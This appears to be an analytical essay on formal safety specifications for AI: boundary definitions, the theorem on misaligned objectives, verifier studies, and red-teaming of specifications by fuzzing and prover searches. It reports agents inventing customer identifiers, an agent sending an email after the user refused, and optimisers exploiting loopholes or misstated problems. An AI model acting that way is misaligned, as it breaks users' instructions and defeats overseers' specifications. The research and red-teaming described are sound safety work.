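Dalrymple's candidate for Q is that an AI system doesn't cross the boundaries of people. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, defined boundaries as a kind of Markov blanket in October 2022, according to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. Let I be the state inside a person, B the state of the boundary (including the senses), and E the state of the environment. The boundary is intact if

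P(Iₜ₊₁ | Iₜ, Bₜ, Eₜ) = P(Iₜ₊₁ | Iₜ, Bₜ)

Once you know the states of the person and the boundary at time t, information about the environment doesn't improve your prediction of the person's next state, because the environment affects the person only through the boundary.

*Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* proposes measuring violations by the information that gets past the blanket. The standard measure of shared information is never negative, so its negative can serve as a feature that is never greater than 0, as the hypothesis requires. This approach is appealing because nobody has to describe what people value. For example, a biologist doesn't need a theory of what bacteria prefer to see that a bacterium dies if its membrane breaks.

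Dalrymple gave a more precise definition in a comment on that post. The definition compares two models of a person that have the same variables. In the simplified model, the outside world acts on the person only through the usual channels, such as the senses. In the other, anything outside can affect anything inside. An action crosses the boundary if it makes the simplified model predict worse, relative to the other model, than it would have without the action. Both models predict the person about equally well after an ordinary conversation, but after a stabbing the simplified model still predicts that the person will be walking around.

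Another commenter had asked about seven cases, and Dalrymple answered each of them:

| Action | Does it cross the person's boundary? |
|---|---|
| Distracting them by talking | Probably not |
| Destroying all their sources of food | Almost surely not |
| Withholding a cure while they are dying | Definitely not |
| Enclosing their house in concrete while they are inside | Probably |
| Giving them food that they would have bought anyway | Probably not |
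| Offering a bad trade that they will accept because of an advert they just saw | Definitely not |
| Showing them the advert | Maybe |

The concrete crosses the boundary because the simplified model assumes that people can walk to the next street. More concrete would change nothing for someone already in prison.

The answers about food and the cure show how much a ban on crossing boundaries leaves out. A system could obey the ban and still let everyone starve. Dalrymple therefore wants to add a few constructive goals, such as providing food and clean water and keeping the atmosphere hospitable. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he agreed that boundaries won't cover all of safety.

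A specification based on boundaries covers violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, because removing a tumour means crossing the patient's Markov blanket. The omission is serious if the specification is supposed to capture what people want, since many would want a cure for cancer more than anything else on the list. It matters much less for existential safety, because cancer has never put humanity at risk of extinction.

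But the line is not always as clear as in these examples. If a factory built by the system releases a chemical that causes tumours twenty years later, the chemical crosses the boundary today, but the tumours appear long after a trajectory of a few weeks has ended. The feature can detect this harm only if the world model represents the chemical's first effects on cells.

Surgery raises a different problem. The definition doesn't mention consent, so an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop an operation even if the patient had agreed to it. Critch has proposed "boundary protocols", which would let people agree to a crossing. Dalrymple thinks these would be strictly better than his own version if they worked, but he said in the dialogue that he didn't see how to fill in the mathematics. A commenter added cases where people would have to choose the boundary themselves, such as whether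 euthanasia always crosses one and how much alcohol you can serve someone before you cross one.

Boundaries also cast some doubt on the premise that people can understand the features. "Don't cross people's boundaries" is easy to understand, but the formal version compares the prediction errors of two causal models. A reader who approves of the plain rule may be surprised that destroying the food supply almost surely doesn't count as crossing a boundary under the formal definition.

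### Objections to any list of duties

Some critics doubt that better definitions would help. One commenter on the post about membranes suspected that any definition would make the boundary either too narrow or too wide. If it is narrow, there will be easy ways to torture or destroy someone without crossing it. If it is wide enough to prevent that, everybody will cross everybody else's boundary all the time, and the rule will become a theory of implied consent. Another reader replied that this was a suspicion without a step-by-step argument. That is fair, but defenders haven't yet produced a definition that avoids both problems.

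Another commenter described how to hurt a man called Steve without touching his boundary, by creating minds he would care about and making them suffer without telling him. The commenter added that closing every loophole people can find won't protect Steve from a clever AI that wants to hurt him, because it will find others. The commenter acknowledged that this argument applies only if an AI already wants to hurt Steve. Dalrymple's plan is supposed to avoid producing such an AI, since training rewards a policy for satisfying the desiderata and gives it no reason to harm anyone for its own sake. But a strong search can still find a harmful loophole if the harm makes the task easier.

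In the thread *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a critic argued that no finite list of duties can ensure existential safety. In the critic's example, an AI automates the whole economy, waits until people no longer know how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Humanity dies out, though the AI never crossed any boundary. A defender answered that an AI that had promised to support people would be stealing from them if it broke the promise. This answer may be good ethics, but it extends boundaries from bodies to agreements, and so loses the simplicity that made boundaries attractive.

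Dalrymple's other devices offer a better answer. A requirement to supply food would forbid the AI to stop while the requirement is in force. A comparison with doing nothing could also help, if "nothing" means that the AI never took over the economy. People would then have kept their skills, so their deaths would count as harm caused by the AI. The deaths would not count as harm if "nothing" means that the AI stops today. A time limit of a few weeks would also give people little chance to forget how to farm.

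### What happens to attributes that nobody mentions

The claim that a short list can protect everything important runs into a mathematical result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective mentions fewer than L of them. They assume that:

- More of any attribute is better for the person, and more of any mentioned attribute raises the robot's score.
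- The attributes compete for limited resources, so at some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The robot keeps optimising until its score is as high as it can get, or grows without limit.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

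Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value of a state is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The objective mentions only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with high diversity and well-being, and none of the four can fall below 0:

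| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Robot's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the robot helps the designer, because revenue and engagement were too low. After the second row, every gain in its score lowers the true value. In the final step, the score rises by 1% and the true value falls by about 12%.

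Ending at the floor isn't always a disaster. In the example, the true value only falls from 16 to about 14. The second theorem shows that the loss has no limit if, for every number u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that any change to the world, taken far enough, is either impossible or bad. Then, for any attribute missing from the objective and any level of value, the robot will push the true value down to that level or below if the attribute's floor is low enough. The theorem also shows that if the condition fails, this outcome is no longer guaranteed for at least one incomplete objective.

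Suppose two attributes, x and y, share a budget, x + y ≤ 10, and the true value is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so reducing an attribute lowers the value more when that attribute is already low. When both are 5, the value is about −0.01. A robot that maximises x pushes y to its minimum. If that minimum is −5, the value falls to about −148, and if it is −10, to about −22,000.

If the list of desiderata omits something people need to survive, such as oxygen in the air, a system that maximises the rest can raise its score by using it up. The theorem assumes that the robot maximises its score without limit and that improving some attributes eventually means sacrificing others. In practice, some good things support each other, as wealth often supports health, and there may be enough spare resources to improve one without harming another. The result shows what unlimited optimisation does in a simple model,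 and nobody has measured how closely real systems follow it.

Economists study a related problem in contracts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite work in which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared misaligned AI with incomplete contracts, which don't specify what should happen in every situation. Contracts are incomplete because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking of every situation and writing it down is expensive. Designers of AI systems also make mistakes, care about things they can't measure, and have limited time.

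The comparison suggests that more effort won't remove the gaps. Contracts work despite their gaps because courts, customs and common sense supply terms that nobody wrote. If you hire someone to paint your house and the contract doesn't mention the windows, the painter still knows not to paint over the glass. Nothing supplies the missing terms in a formal specification, so whatever it doesn't forbid is in F.

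### Limits in place of maximisation

Dalrymple's features are a way to avoid unlimited optimisation. Since no feature can exceed 0, a system that has brought them all to 0 cannot improve on them. In a footnote to their position paper, Dalrymple and colleagues generalise this into a requirement that it be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that optimisation can stop. In his 2023 list, Dalrymple also wants to cap the probability of success that the system aims for, for example at 98%. Without a cap, the system could always make success slightly more certain by acquiring more power.

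The theorem doesn't cover such features, because it assumes that the robot's score always rises with the mentioned attributes. Suppose the designer in the example requires revenue and engagement to be at least 5 each and rewards nothing beyond that. Starting from the first row, the robot has to take resources from diversity and well-being until it meets these minimums. If it takes no more than it needs and treats diversity and well-being equally, it stops at 5, 5, 5 and 5, which is the best possible state. With minimums of 7, it would stop at 7, 7, 1 and 1, and no state would satisfy minimums of 8.

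The limits also allow 5, 5, 0 and 0. This state wastes half the budget and has a true value of 10, below the maximiser's 14.14. Limits remove the incentive to use up the attributes that the objective leaves out, but they don't protect those attributes. A guarantee has to cover every state in F, including those that a sensible system would have no reason to choose.

This gap closes if every attribute people value has its own limit. But then people have to know every attribute they value, which the hypothesis was supposed to make unnecessary. Each additional limit also makes it harder to satisfy all of them at once.

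Another remedy is for the robot to hold all the unmentioned attributes constant. Any gain in its score is then a real gain, provided the score reflects how people value the mentioned attributes when the others are at those levels. In the example, a robot that starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7 can do nothing, because the budget is fully used. From 1, 1, 5 and 5, it can raise the first two to 5, which increases the true value from 12 to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who consider this remedy, say the difficulty is making a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

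Dalrymple's list contains a version of this remedy. The score should fall as the world diverges from the status quo, defined as what would happen if no powerful AI acted. This penalty would serve as the unwritten term that a formal specification lacks, because it would discourage the system from changing things the desiderata don't cover. On its own, the penalty could lead the system to force the world to match its forecast of the status quo, for example by stopping people from changing their minds. Dalrymple therefore proposes leaving human behaviour very uncertain in the world model, without assigning probabilities to what people will do. The system would then best limit the worst-case divergence by leaving people alone.

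Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss conservative specifications, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety. One such specification requires that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. They don't expect proxies for harm to work by default. A proxy may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy, so a specification for a strong optimiser may need to be very accurate.

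### Persuasion

A commenter on Dalrymple's 2023 post described a possible catastrophe that seems especially hard to put on a list: "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane". To forbid it, a specification has to separate harmful persuasion from ordinary argument. The commenter objected that to decide whether an argument is leading people to a wrong conclusion about what to value, you would need a full account of human values or of good philosophical reasoning, and the hypothesis was supposed to work without either.

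Dalrymple replied that his architecture avoids the accidental form of the problem. The only argument the superintelligent part of the system submits is a proof that its policy satisfies the specification. People settle the moral questions while drafting the specification, with help from AI assistants no smarter than humans. The policy is unlikely to spread propaganda, because propaganda would make people diverge from the status quo. He conceded that somebody could misuse the architecture by adding a detailed model of how human brains respond to language, but he considers this a governance problem.

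The reply works well against arguments aimed at the overseers, since persuasion has no effect on a proof checker. It works less well for what the policy does once it is running. The commenter asked how Dalrymple would define divergence, given that almost everything a useful system does will have ripple effects on people's lives. A definition would have to permit the effects of a new water supply and forbid those of a persuasion campaign, and drawing that distinction looks much like the original problem.

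In his comment about boundaries a few months later, Dalrymple called persuasion a weak point of the concept. Crude adverts use ordinary channels, so they may not cross a boundary, though he considers existing advertising pretty bad. He suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Isolated, human-level supervisory AIs would reject any action they could interpret as a meaningful message.

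Logically, this suggestion largely answers the objection. A rule that bans all messages also bans the harmful ones, even if nobody can say exactly which those are. F only has to lie inside Safe to be sufficient for safety, so people don't need to know exactly where Safe ends. But the rule would greatly limit a system, which couldn't explain a medical diagnosis or answer a question. The rule also relies on the judgement of the supervisory AIs, which may miss a hidden message. And a system that controls prices, jobs or entertainment can change what people think without sending them anything that looks like a message.

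### Keeping within the limits

The hypothesis also requires that a system can keep the features at 0. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) separates stopping bad actions from finding good ones. It tested AI agents that served simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The agents could change bookings and orders, but they had to follow rules such as verifying a customer's identity first. In some versions, a second copy of the model checked each proposed action. It blocked those it considered forbidden and explained why, and the agent could then try again.

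The checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden proposals, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks correctly without breaking a rule. The 94% figure is for GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks. With a checker that had the explicit rules, this model completed 21.5% of those tasks, but only 0.6% without a violation.

Agents did no better without the checker, safely completing 0% to 2.6% of tasks, compared with 0% to 5.3% with it. The models were also weak at the tasks themselves. Even counting tasks where they broke rules, they completed 5% to 29%, depending on the setting.

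Sah and colleagues report that when the checker blocked an action, the agent got stuck in a loop or stalled nearly 85% of the time instead of finding a permitted alternative. The extra checking also at least doubled the amount of text the models processed.

Most violations in the shop involved invented customer details. In one case without a checker, a customer hesitated to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The software accepted this, and the agent completed the task. The checker reportedly stopped 94% of all violations, but the study found fewer clean successes than that figure implies, so the checker and the later audit probably counted different things. Sah and colleagues say checkers of this kind have difficulty distinguishing identifiers the customer provided from ones the model invented. They propose a fixed rule that every identifier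 in an action must have appeared earlier in the session. This rule is a small formal specification that a program could enforce exactly.

The study is weak evidence about the hypothesis. Both models were small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and the checker was a language model, so nothing was formally proved. Dantas and colleagues point out that the finding rests on this one study and needs independent replication. Dalrymple's plan also trains a policy to satisfy the desiderata from the start, whereas the checker in this study reviewed actions only after the agents had chosen them. Still, the study illustrates why the hypothesis needs to distinguish between whether a specification permits a correct solution and whether an agent can find it, since the rules permitted a correct way to complete the tasks but the agents mostly couldn't find it.

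The difficulty of keeping the features at 0 also depends on whose actions they cover. If they cover only the system's own actions, a system that does nothing scores perfectly. But it also does nothing about a pandemic that somebody else releases or a rival who builds a dangerous AI, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee existential safety. If the features cover everyone's actions, a perfect score would mean a world almost without violence, which no society has achieved. A system that enforced this would need enormous power over people.

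Dalrymple combines the two. For an initial period, while the system builds infrastructure across the planet, the features would count only the difference its own actions make. After that, they would count everything. This makes the beginning easier, but existential safety eventually depends on the much harder task.

### A few weeks at a time

The time limit makes every other premise easier to believe. A specification for the next three weeks can assume that most of the world will stay the same, while one that must last for decades has to anticipate new technologies and ways of life. A deadline also weakens the system's incentive to gather power, because the power has to be useful before the system shuts down.

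Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives some support for working in short steps. They let the person replace the robot's objective at regular intervals, and assume that the robot never wastes resources. Each step then makes the person better off if the objective always includes the attributes where extra resources would currently do the most good, and if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. On the recommendation site, the objective should start with revenue and engagement. Once all four attributes are at 5, none has priority, and the designer should switch the robot off. Without the assumption about waste, switching the robot off immediately gives the best worst-case result, which is no gain.

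Even a short deployment can have effects after it ends. The chemical might cause tumours twenty years later, and a dam built in three weeks might fail the following week. Since the features describe finite trajectories, people have to decide how far past the shutdown the world model should predict, and its predictions get worse the further ahead they go.

The limit also loses much of its value if people keep renewing the system. Suppose each week carries an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Over three weeks the risk is about 0.3%, but over ten years of weekly renewals it is about 41%. People could lower the weekly risk by improving the specification between runs, but they would also come to depend on the system, which would make it harder to stop.

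Dalrymple says the specification must be good enough to keep most people "physically and mentally intact" if they are to change course between runs. If a system changes what people want during its first few weeks, they may gladly renew it and see nothing to correct. A time limit therefore does less to contain persuasion than any other gap in the list.

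## Searching for cases that satisfy the specification and leave people unhappy

Critics found most of the gaps in Dalrymple's hypothesis by inventing stories, such as the one about an AI that runs the economy and then stops maintaining the machines. The elicitors' second job is to look for such stories systematically for every draft of the specification, before any system acts on it. Kolly and Segerie also hope that this red-teaming will expose harmful desiderata from the bargaining among stakeholders, though they are unsure how robust the process would be.

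### The loop

The search repeats five steps:

1. A generator proposes a trajectory.
2. A program checks whether the trajectory satisfies the specification. If it doesn't, the search discards it.
3. Somebody judges the trajectory. If people would accept it, the search goes back to step 1.
4. If people would reject it, the search has found an edge case, and the author repairs the specification to exclude it.
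5. A program checks that the new version still allows a stored collection of good trajectories. The search then starts again on the new version.

A program can check quickly and exactly whether a trajectory satisfies a formal specification. Judging whether the trajectory would leave people unhappy is slow, and how far anyone can trust that judgment is a separate problem. The stored collection prevents an author from ending the search at once by writing a specification that forbids everything.

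Computer scientists use a similar loop to write programs automatically. One component proposes a program, a checker finds an input on which the program fails, and the next proposal has to handle that input. The checker has an exact definition of failure, whereas the search for edge cases depends on people's reactions.

Someone testing whether a system obeys its rules looks for a trajectory outside F. If a controller in a concert hall plays music at 85 decibels, the controller is at fault. Red-teaming a specification means searching inside F instead, so it doesn't require a controller. The tester also can't use the specification as the standard of good behaviour, because the specification is being tested.

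### Three rounds on the rule for hearing

Take Dalrymple's rule ∀i □(Lᵢ < 80), and count a trajectory as safe if nobody suffers a serious injury.

A generator produces a case in which a town's ventilation system hums at 79 decibels in every room, continuously for 40 years. The program's check confirms that the level never reaches 80. Someone then has to consult research on hearing to judge the case. In 1974, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) identified an average of 70 decibels over 24 hours as the level that protects nearly everyone from measurable hearing loss over a lifetime. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommends limiting workers' exposure to an average of 85 decibels over eight hours.

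These figures can be compared only over the same period. If the sound energy of 24 hours arrives within eight, the average level over those eight hours is higher by 10 log₁₀(24/8), or about 4.8 decibels:

| | Average over 24 hours | Same energy within 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| EPA level | 70 | 74.8 |
| Constant hum | 79 | 83.8 |
| NIOSH limit | 80.2 | 85 |

The hum carries about eight times as much energy as the EPA's level, yet it stays below NIOSH's limit. However, NIOSH assumes a five-day working week, and counting seven days of the hum as five adds another 1.5 decibels, which brings it to 85.2, just over the limit. NIOSH also accepts some damage at 85 decibels, estimating that 40 years at that level would cause material hearing loss in about 8% of workers.

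The hum would therefore damage some people's hearing, so the rule isn't enough to keep people safe. The case refutes the scientific claim behind the rule, at least for exposure lasting years. Over the few weeks that Dalrymple had in mind, the hum would do much less harm.

The author could repair the rule by adding a limit on Aᵢ, person i's average level over the past 24 hours:

∀i □(Lᵢ < 80 ∧ Aᵢ < 70)

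If the author replaced the old limit instead of adding to it, the specification would allow a one-second blast of 119 decibels in an otherwise silent day, because the 24-hour average would stay below 70. The repair also forbids some good outcomes, such as an orchestra playing for four hours at 79 decibels. That brings the 24-hour average to 71.2 decibels, although one such day does no lasting harm.

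In the next round, the generator proposes a fire at night in which the system silences the alarm and people die in their sleep. No sound reaches 80 decibels, so the trajectory satisfies both limits, which again shows that they are not sufficient for safety. This case is worse than the hum because the limits often also rule out the trajectory in which the alarm wakes everyone. A typical household smoke alarm produces about 85 decibels at three metres, which is over the 80-decibel limit.

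The obvious repair is an exception for alarms, where ∨ means "or":

∀i □((Lᵢ < 80 ∧ Aᵢ < 70) ∨ alarm)

But this allows any noise at all while an alarm is sounding. A system with a reward for loud music could set off the alarm first. The formula also doesn't require the alarm to sound when there is a fire. A better version would exempt only the sound of the alarm itself during a fire, and would add

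□(fire → ◇[0,10] alarm)

so that the alarm has to start within ten seconds. The world model now needs variables for fires and for the source of each sound. The new version forbids the monthly test of the alarm, because there is no fire, and it permits the system to start fires as long as the alarm goes off. Each repair brings in a new term, and its definition may be wrong too.

In the last round, every home plays the same four-second advertising jingle at 40 decibels, on repeat during waking hours for a year. This is below the 45 decibels the EPA identified as low enough to avoid annoyance indoors. The jingle injures nobody, but almost everybody would find it unbearable. The case shows that a world can meet the specification and still leave people dissatisfied, but it doesn't show that such a world can be unsafe.

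If the specification is meant only for safety, the author can record this case and leave the rule alone. Repairing the rule would also be risky, because a ban on any sound that somebody within earshot objects to would forbid crying babies and playgrounds. The person who judges a trajectory should therefore say both whether people would reject it and whether it would seriously injure anyone.

### Where the cases come from

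People can write such cases by hand, as competitors on Codeforces do with their hacks, but a project would need thousands for every draft. Programs can generate them in several ways, which tend to find different things:

| Generator | How it works | What it might find for the rule on hearing | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Writes a situation in plain words | The silenced fire alarm | Situations unlike anything it has read about |
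| Solver | Finds values for the world model's variables that satisfy the formula | A town with no people in it | Anything for which the model has no variable |
| Fuzzer | Alters earlier cases and keeps those that come closer to a target | A hum that creeps up from 60 to 79 decibels | Problems for which nobody has defined a target |
| Optimiser | Looks for the highest score that the specification permits | Music in every minute of the day and night | Bad cases that score no better than good ones |

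The empty town satisfies the rule because a statement about every person is true if there are no people. A person reading the formula would probably never think of this, but a solver may return it first because it is so simple. The failure is serious because a system could satisfy the rule by quietly killing everyone.

### Situations that language models write

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for faults in the plain-language documents that AI companies use to specify their models' behaviour. They started from 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models then wrote requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one request, a user about to face the board wants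 a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The models also wrote versions in which the user leaned strongly towards one of the values, bringing the total to more than 410,000 requests.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and Claude 4 Opus rated how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that models trained on a clear text should answer alike, so strong disagreement may indicate a fault in it. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests in a varied set of 300,000.

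To test this reasoning, they had three models judge whether answers by five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. By majority vote, all five answers failed for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and for 5.1% of requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. Disagreement therefore helps to find problems, although all five answers rarely fail even on those requests.

Some of the faults were contradictions. For example, the Model Spec requires a model to assume that users have good intentions, but also restricts dangerous information. If a request might come from a legitimate researcher, answering can violate the restriction and refusing can violate the requirement to assume good intentions. When both happen, no response complies, so F is empty for that request. This is the opposite of an edge case, because the document forbids too much.

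Other faults were closer to what the elicitors are supposed to find. A user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges found every answer compliant, so a bare refusal is an edge case if it would leave the user unhappy.

The study's judges also often disagreed about whether an answer complied with the principles, a problem that formal specifications avoid. Each pair of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. One answer gave a parent the home-school science curriculum they had asked for, without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements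 and attributed most of them to different readings of the principles. When a specification is written in plain language, the search may therefore stall at its second step, deciding whether an answer complies, before anyone asks whether people would be happy with it.

Filtering by disagreement misses faults when the models agree. Zhang and colleagues used other means to find one such case, in which all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec tells them to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. More worryingly, the models that wrote the scenarios often refused to write dangerous ones, so serious biological and chemical risks are underrepresented. A search for catastrophes would need generators without those restrictions, and careful control over who can use them. The models in the study are now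 old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers can repeat the procedure with newer models.

### Cases that a solver derives from the rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a version of the whole loop to companies that want to check what their chatbots tell people. A language model turns a document, such as a staff handbook, into formal rules, and a service called Automated Reasoning checks compares the chatbot's answers with them. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends that users first review scenarios that the service generates from the rules. Each scenario is a set of variable values that the rules allow, and the scenarios most likely to be wrong come first.

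In AWS's example, the handbook entitles full-time employees to parental leave after 12 months. The service might generate an employee who has worked full time for three months and is eligible. This could happen if the rule is

(full-time ∧ months ≥ 12) → eligible

The formula determines who is eligible after a year but doesn't cover employees with less time, so it allows the scenario with the three-month employee. The author rejects the scenario and explains in plain words that employees need at least 12 months. The service then proposes a change to the rules, which the author reviews before accepting.

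A natural change is to add the reverse arrow, so that only full-time employees with 12 months of service are eligible. That excludes the bad scenario, but it could also exclude people who should get leave. If another page of the handbook gives adoptive parents leave after six months, the repaired rules contradict it. AWS's procedure offers some protection because each scenario the author accepts becomes a test of whether later versions still allow it. If the author has already accepted a scenario in which an adoptive parent with seven months of service gets leave, the test would expose the mistake.

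The author judges the scenarios by what they know about the company rather than by the handbook, so they can discover that the handbook itself is wrong. Other parts of the service compare texts with each other. AWS explains that a fidelity report scores how accurately the rules represent the source document and links each rule to the statements it is based on. Question-and-answer tests check, for example, that the service translates "2 years" into 24 months.

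AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced a workflow that automates more of the repair by deducing which changes would make the rules pass the author's tests. This saves work, but passing is a weak standard when there are few tests. If the only bad example is an employee with three months of service, a rule that excludes employees with exactly three months but allows those with two would pass. An author who uses such a workflow should generate new scenarios after every repair.

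The service can't generate a case that needs a variable the rules lack, such as a manager who grants an employee's leave and then dismisses them for taking it. But when it checks a text, it lists the statements it could not translate, and these may point to a missing variable. AWS's documentation has no figures on how many faulty rules authors find or miss this way, so the service is evidence that companies can run the loop on ordinary documents, but not of how well the loop works.

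### Fuzzing an agent's own rules

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *No Attack Required*, applied fuzzing to conversations with AI agents. They tested "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for jobs such as managing documents. Many skills contain safety rules in plain language, such as a rule that the agent must get the user's confirmation before deleting anything.

Their fuzzer turns this rule into a pattern to look for in the record of an agent's actions, namely a path from the user's request to a deletion with no confirmation in between. A run scores one third if it contains a request, two thirds if it also contains a deletion, and one if no confirmation separates them. A language model rewrites the user's messages, for example by mentioning a fire alarm and demanding that the agent delete a draft at once. The fuzzer learns which kinds of rewriting raise the score and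 uses them more often. It excludes hidden instructions meant to trick the agent, so every message is something an ordinary user might write.

Fuzzing 402 skills for an average of 11 minutes each found 120 that broke at least one of their own rules. Searching intelligently for a defined target helped in a comparison on 50 skills, where the full fuzzer found violations in 17 and a version that reworded messages with fixed templates found them in eight.

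These tests measure obedience, so most of their findings lie outside F. But many of the failures began with the wording of a rule. One skill required the agent to show a plan and ask for a "yes" before sending an email. The agent asked and the user refused, but the agent sent the email anyway because it treated the details the user had given earlier as consent. The rule never defined confirmation. Reading the rules more carefully might not have helped, since Claude Opus 4.6 had rated every safety rule in 46 of the 120 failing skills as well written.

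A few of the defects are genuine edge cases. A skill for managing remote computers requires confirmation before the agent adds a machine to its list, but not before it removes one or changes file permissions. An agent that removes a machine without asking obeys every rule but may still anger the owner. The fuzzer can catch some of these omissions because it adds a few universal targets to every run, such as deletions without confirmation, whether or not the skill mentions them. These targets amount to a small part of W that somebody wrote down in advance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the fuzzer can't detect other missing rules.

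Red-teaming a specification with this technique would require a different score. The fuzzer would keep only runs that satisfy every rule, and favour those that a language model expects people to dislike most. This score would give the search the kind of guidance that accounted for the improvement on the 50 skills, but the model's mistakes about what people dislike would also misdirect the search.

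### Proofs of the question as written

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence of what an optimiser does with a faulty specification. A mathematician states a conjecture, and an AI prover searches for any argument that settles it. Here, F contains the proofs that settle the statement as written, and W contains those that settle the question the mathematician meant.

Paul Erdős left over a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Number 728 asks whether, for positive numbers ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n such that

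a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!

where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Both a and b have to be greater than εn, and a + b has to be greater than n + C log n. As long as ε is below 1, there is a trick. If b equals n, both expressions become a! × n!, and every number divides itself. Any sufficiently large a then satisfies the other conditions, so the question has an answer that teaches nobody anything.

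The repair requires ε to be small and adds an upper limit, a + b < n + C′ log n, where C′ is any number greater than C. If b equals n, a must now be greater than εn and less than C′ log n, which is impossible once n is large. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) wrote up a proof of a version with two such constants. The proof was by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic.

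In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) measured how often technically correct solutions fail to answer the intended question. In December 2025, they ran a research agent based on Google's Gemini on all 700 problems that Bloom's site still listed as open. Experts were able to grade 200 of its candidate solutions and found 137 wrong and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the correct ones answered the question Erdős intended. The other 50 were valid arguments, but they relied on a misreading of the problem or a faulty statement of it.

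Those 50 problems are 7% of the 700 but account for 79% of the technically correct solutions. The agent wasn't looking for faulty statements, but a misread or misstated problem is often easier to solve than the intended one, so a search for anything that counts as a solution ends up finding solutions to the faulty versions. Similarly, if one item in fourteen on a list of desiderata is faulty, that item could account for most of what a system does.

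The comparison is limited because the agent read the problems in plain English. Most of the misunderstandings arose because nobody had told it the website's conventions for technical terms, and formal statements would have settled those. But some faults came from copying errors or from Erdős himself. The website had copied his text for problem 75 accurately, and the agent had solved a nontrivial problem, but outside experts then found that his formulation was flawed.

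### Using provers to repair the statements

*Formal Conjectures*, a project led by Google DeepMind, uses this weakness to find and correct faulty statements. Its public collection contains 7,559 statements in the proof language Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. AI provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and people inspect the results (*Formal Conjectures*, 2026). Most of the results reveal a misstatement rather than a discovery. Contributors then correct the statement, and the provers try again. The project also runs a prover on new submissions before accepting them.

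The contributors have corrected 291 misstatements so far, some of which people found without a prover. They fall into groups that match the difference between a bad translation and bad words:

| Where the fault arose | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean (F differs from S) | 252 | A misplaced bracket changed the claim |
| Convention that the text left unstated | 23 | The author meant only sufficiently large numbers |
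| Source text (S differs from W) | 16 | Problem 728 lacked its upper limit |

One translation defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one in which every coefficient is odd. In Lean, a polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, and those beyond its highest power are all zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Contributors try to prevent such errors by writing small test statements whose answers they already know. If a prover disproves an easy statement that should be true, a definition is probably wrong. People who write desiderata could likewise test them on situations that everyone judges the same way.

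The loop misses some faults. An audit of 100 statements from an early release, most of them solved problems or tests, found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven were about as hard as the originals or harder, four could not be proved as written, and three claimed less than they should, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety specification. Provers quickly expose a misstatement that makes a problem trivial, but one that turns a hard problem into a different hard problem can go unnoticed until somebody solves it.

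Formalizing human desires is likely to produce more misstatements than formalizing conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. *OEIS Open* (2026) notes that these conjectures carry relatively little risk because they mostly involve simple operations and don't depend on long chains of definitions. A desire about harm depends on definitions of a person, an injury and a cause, and each of those depends on other definitions.

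### Looking for loopholes before training

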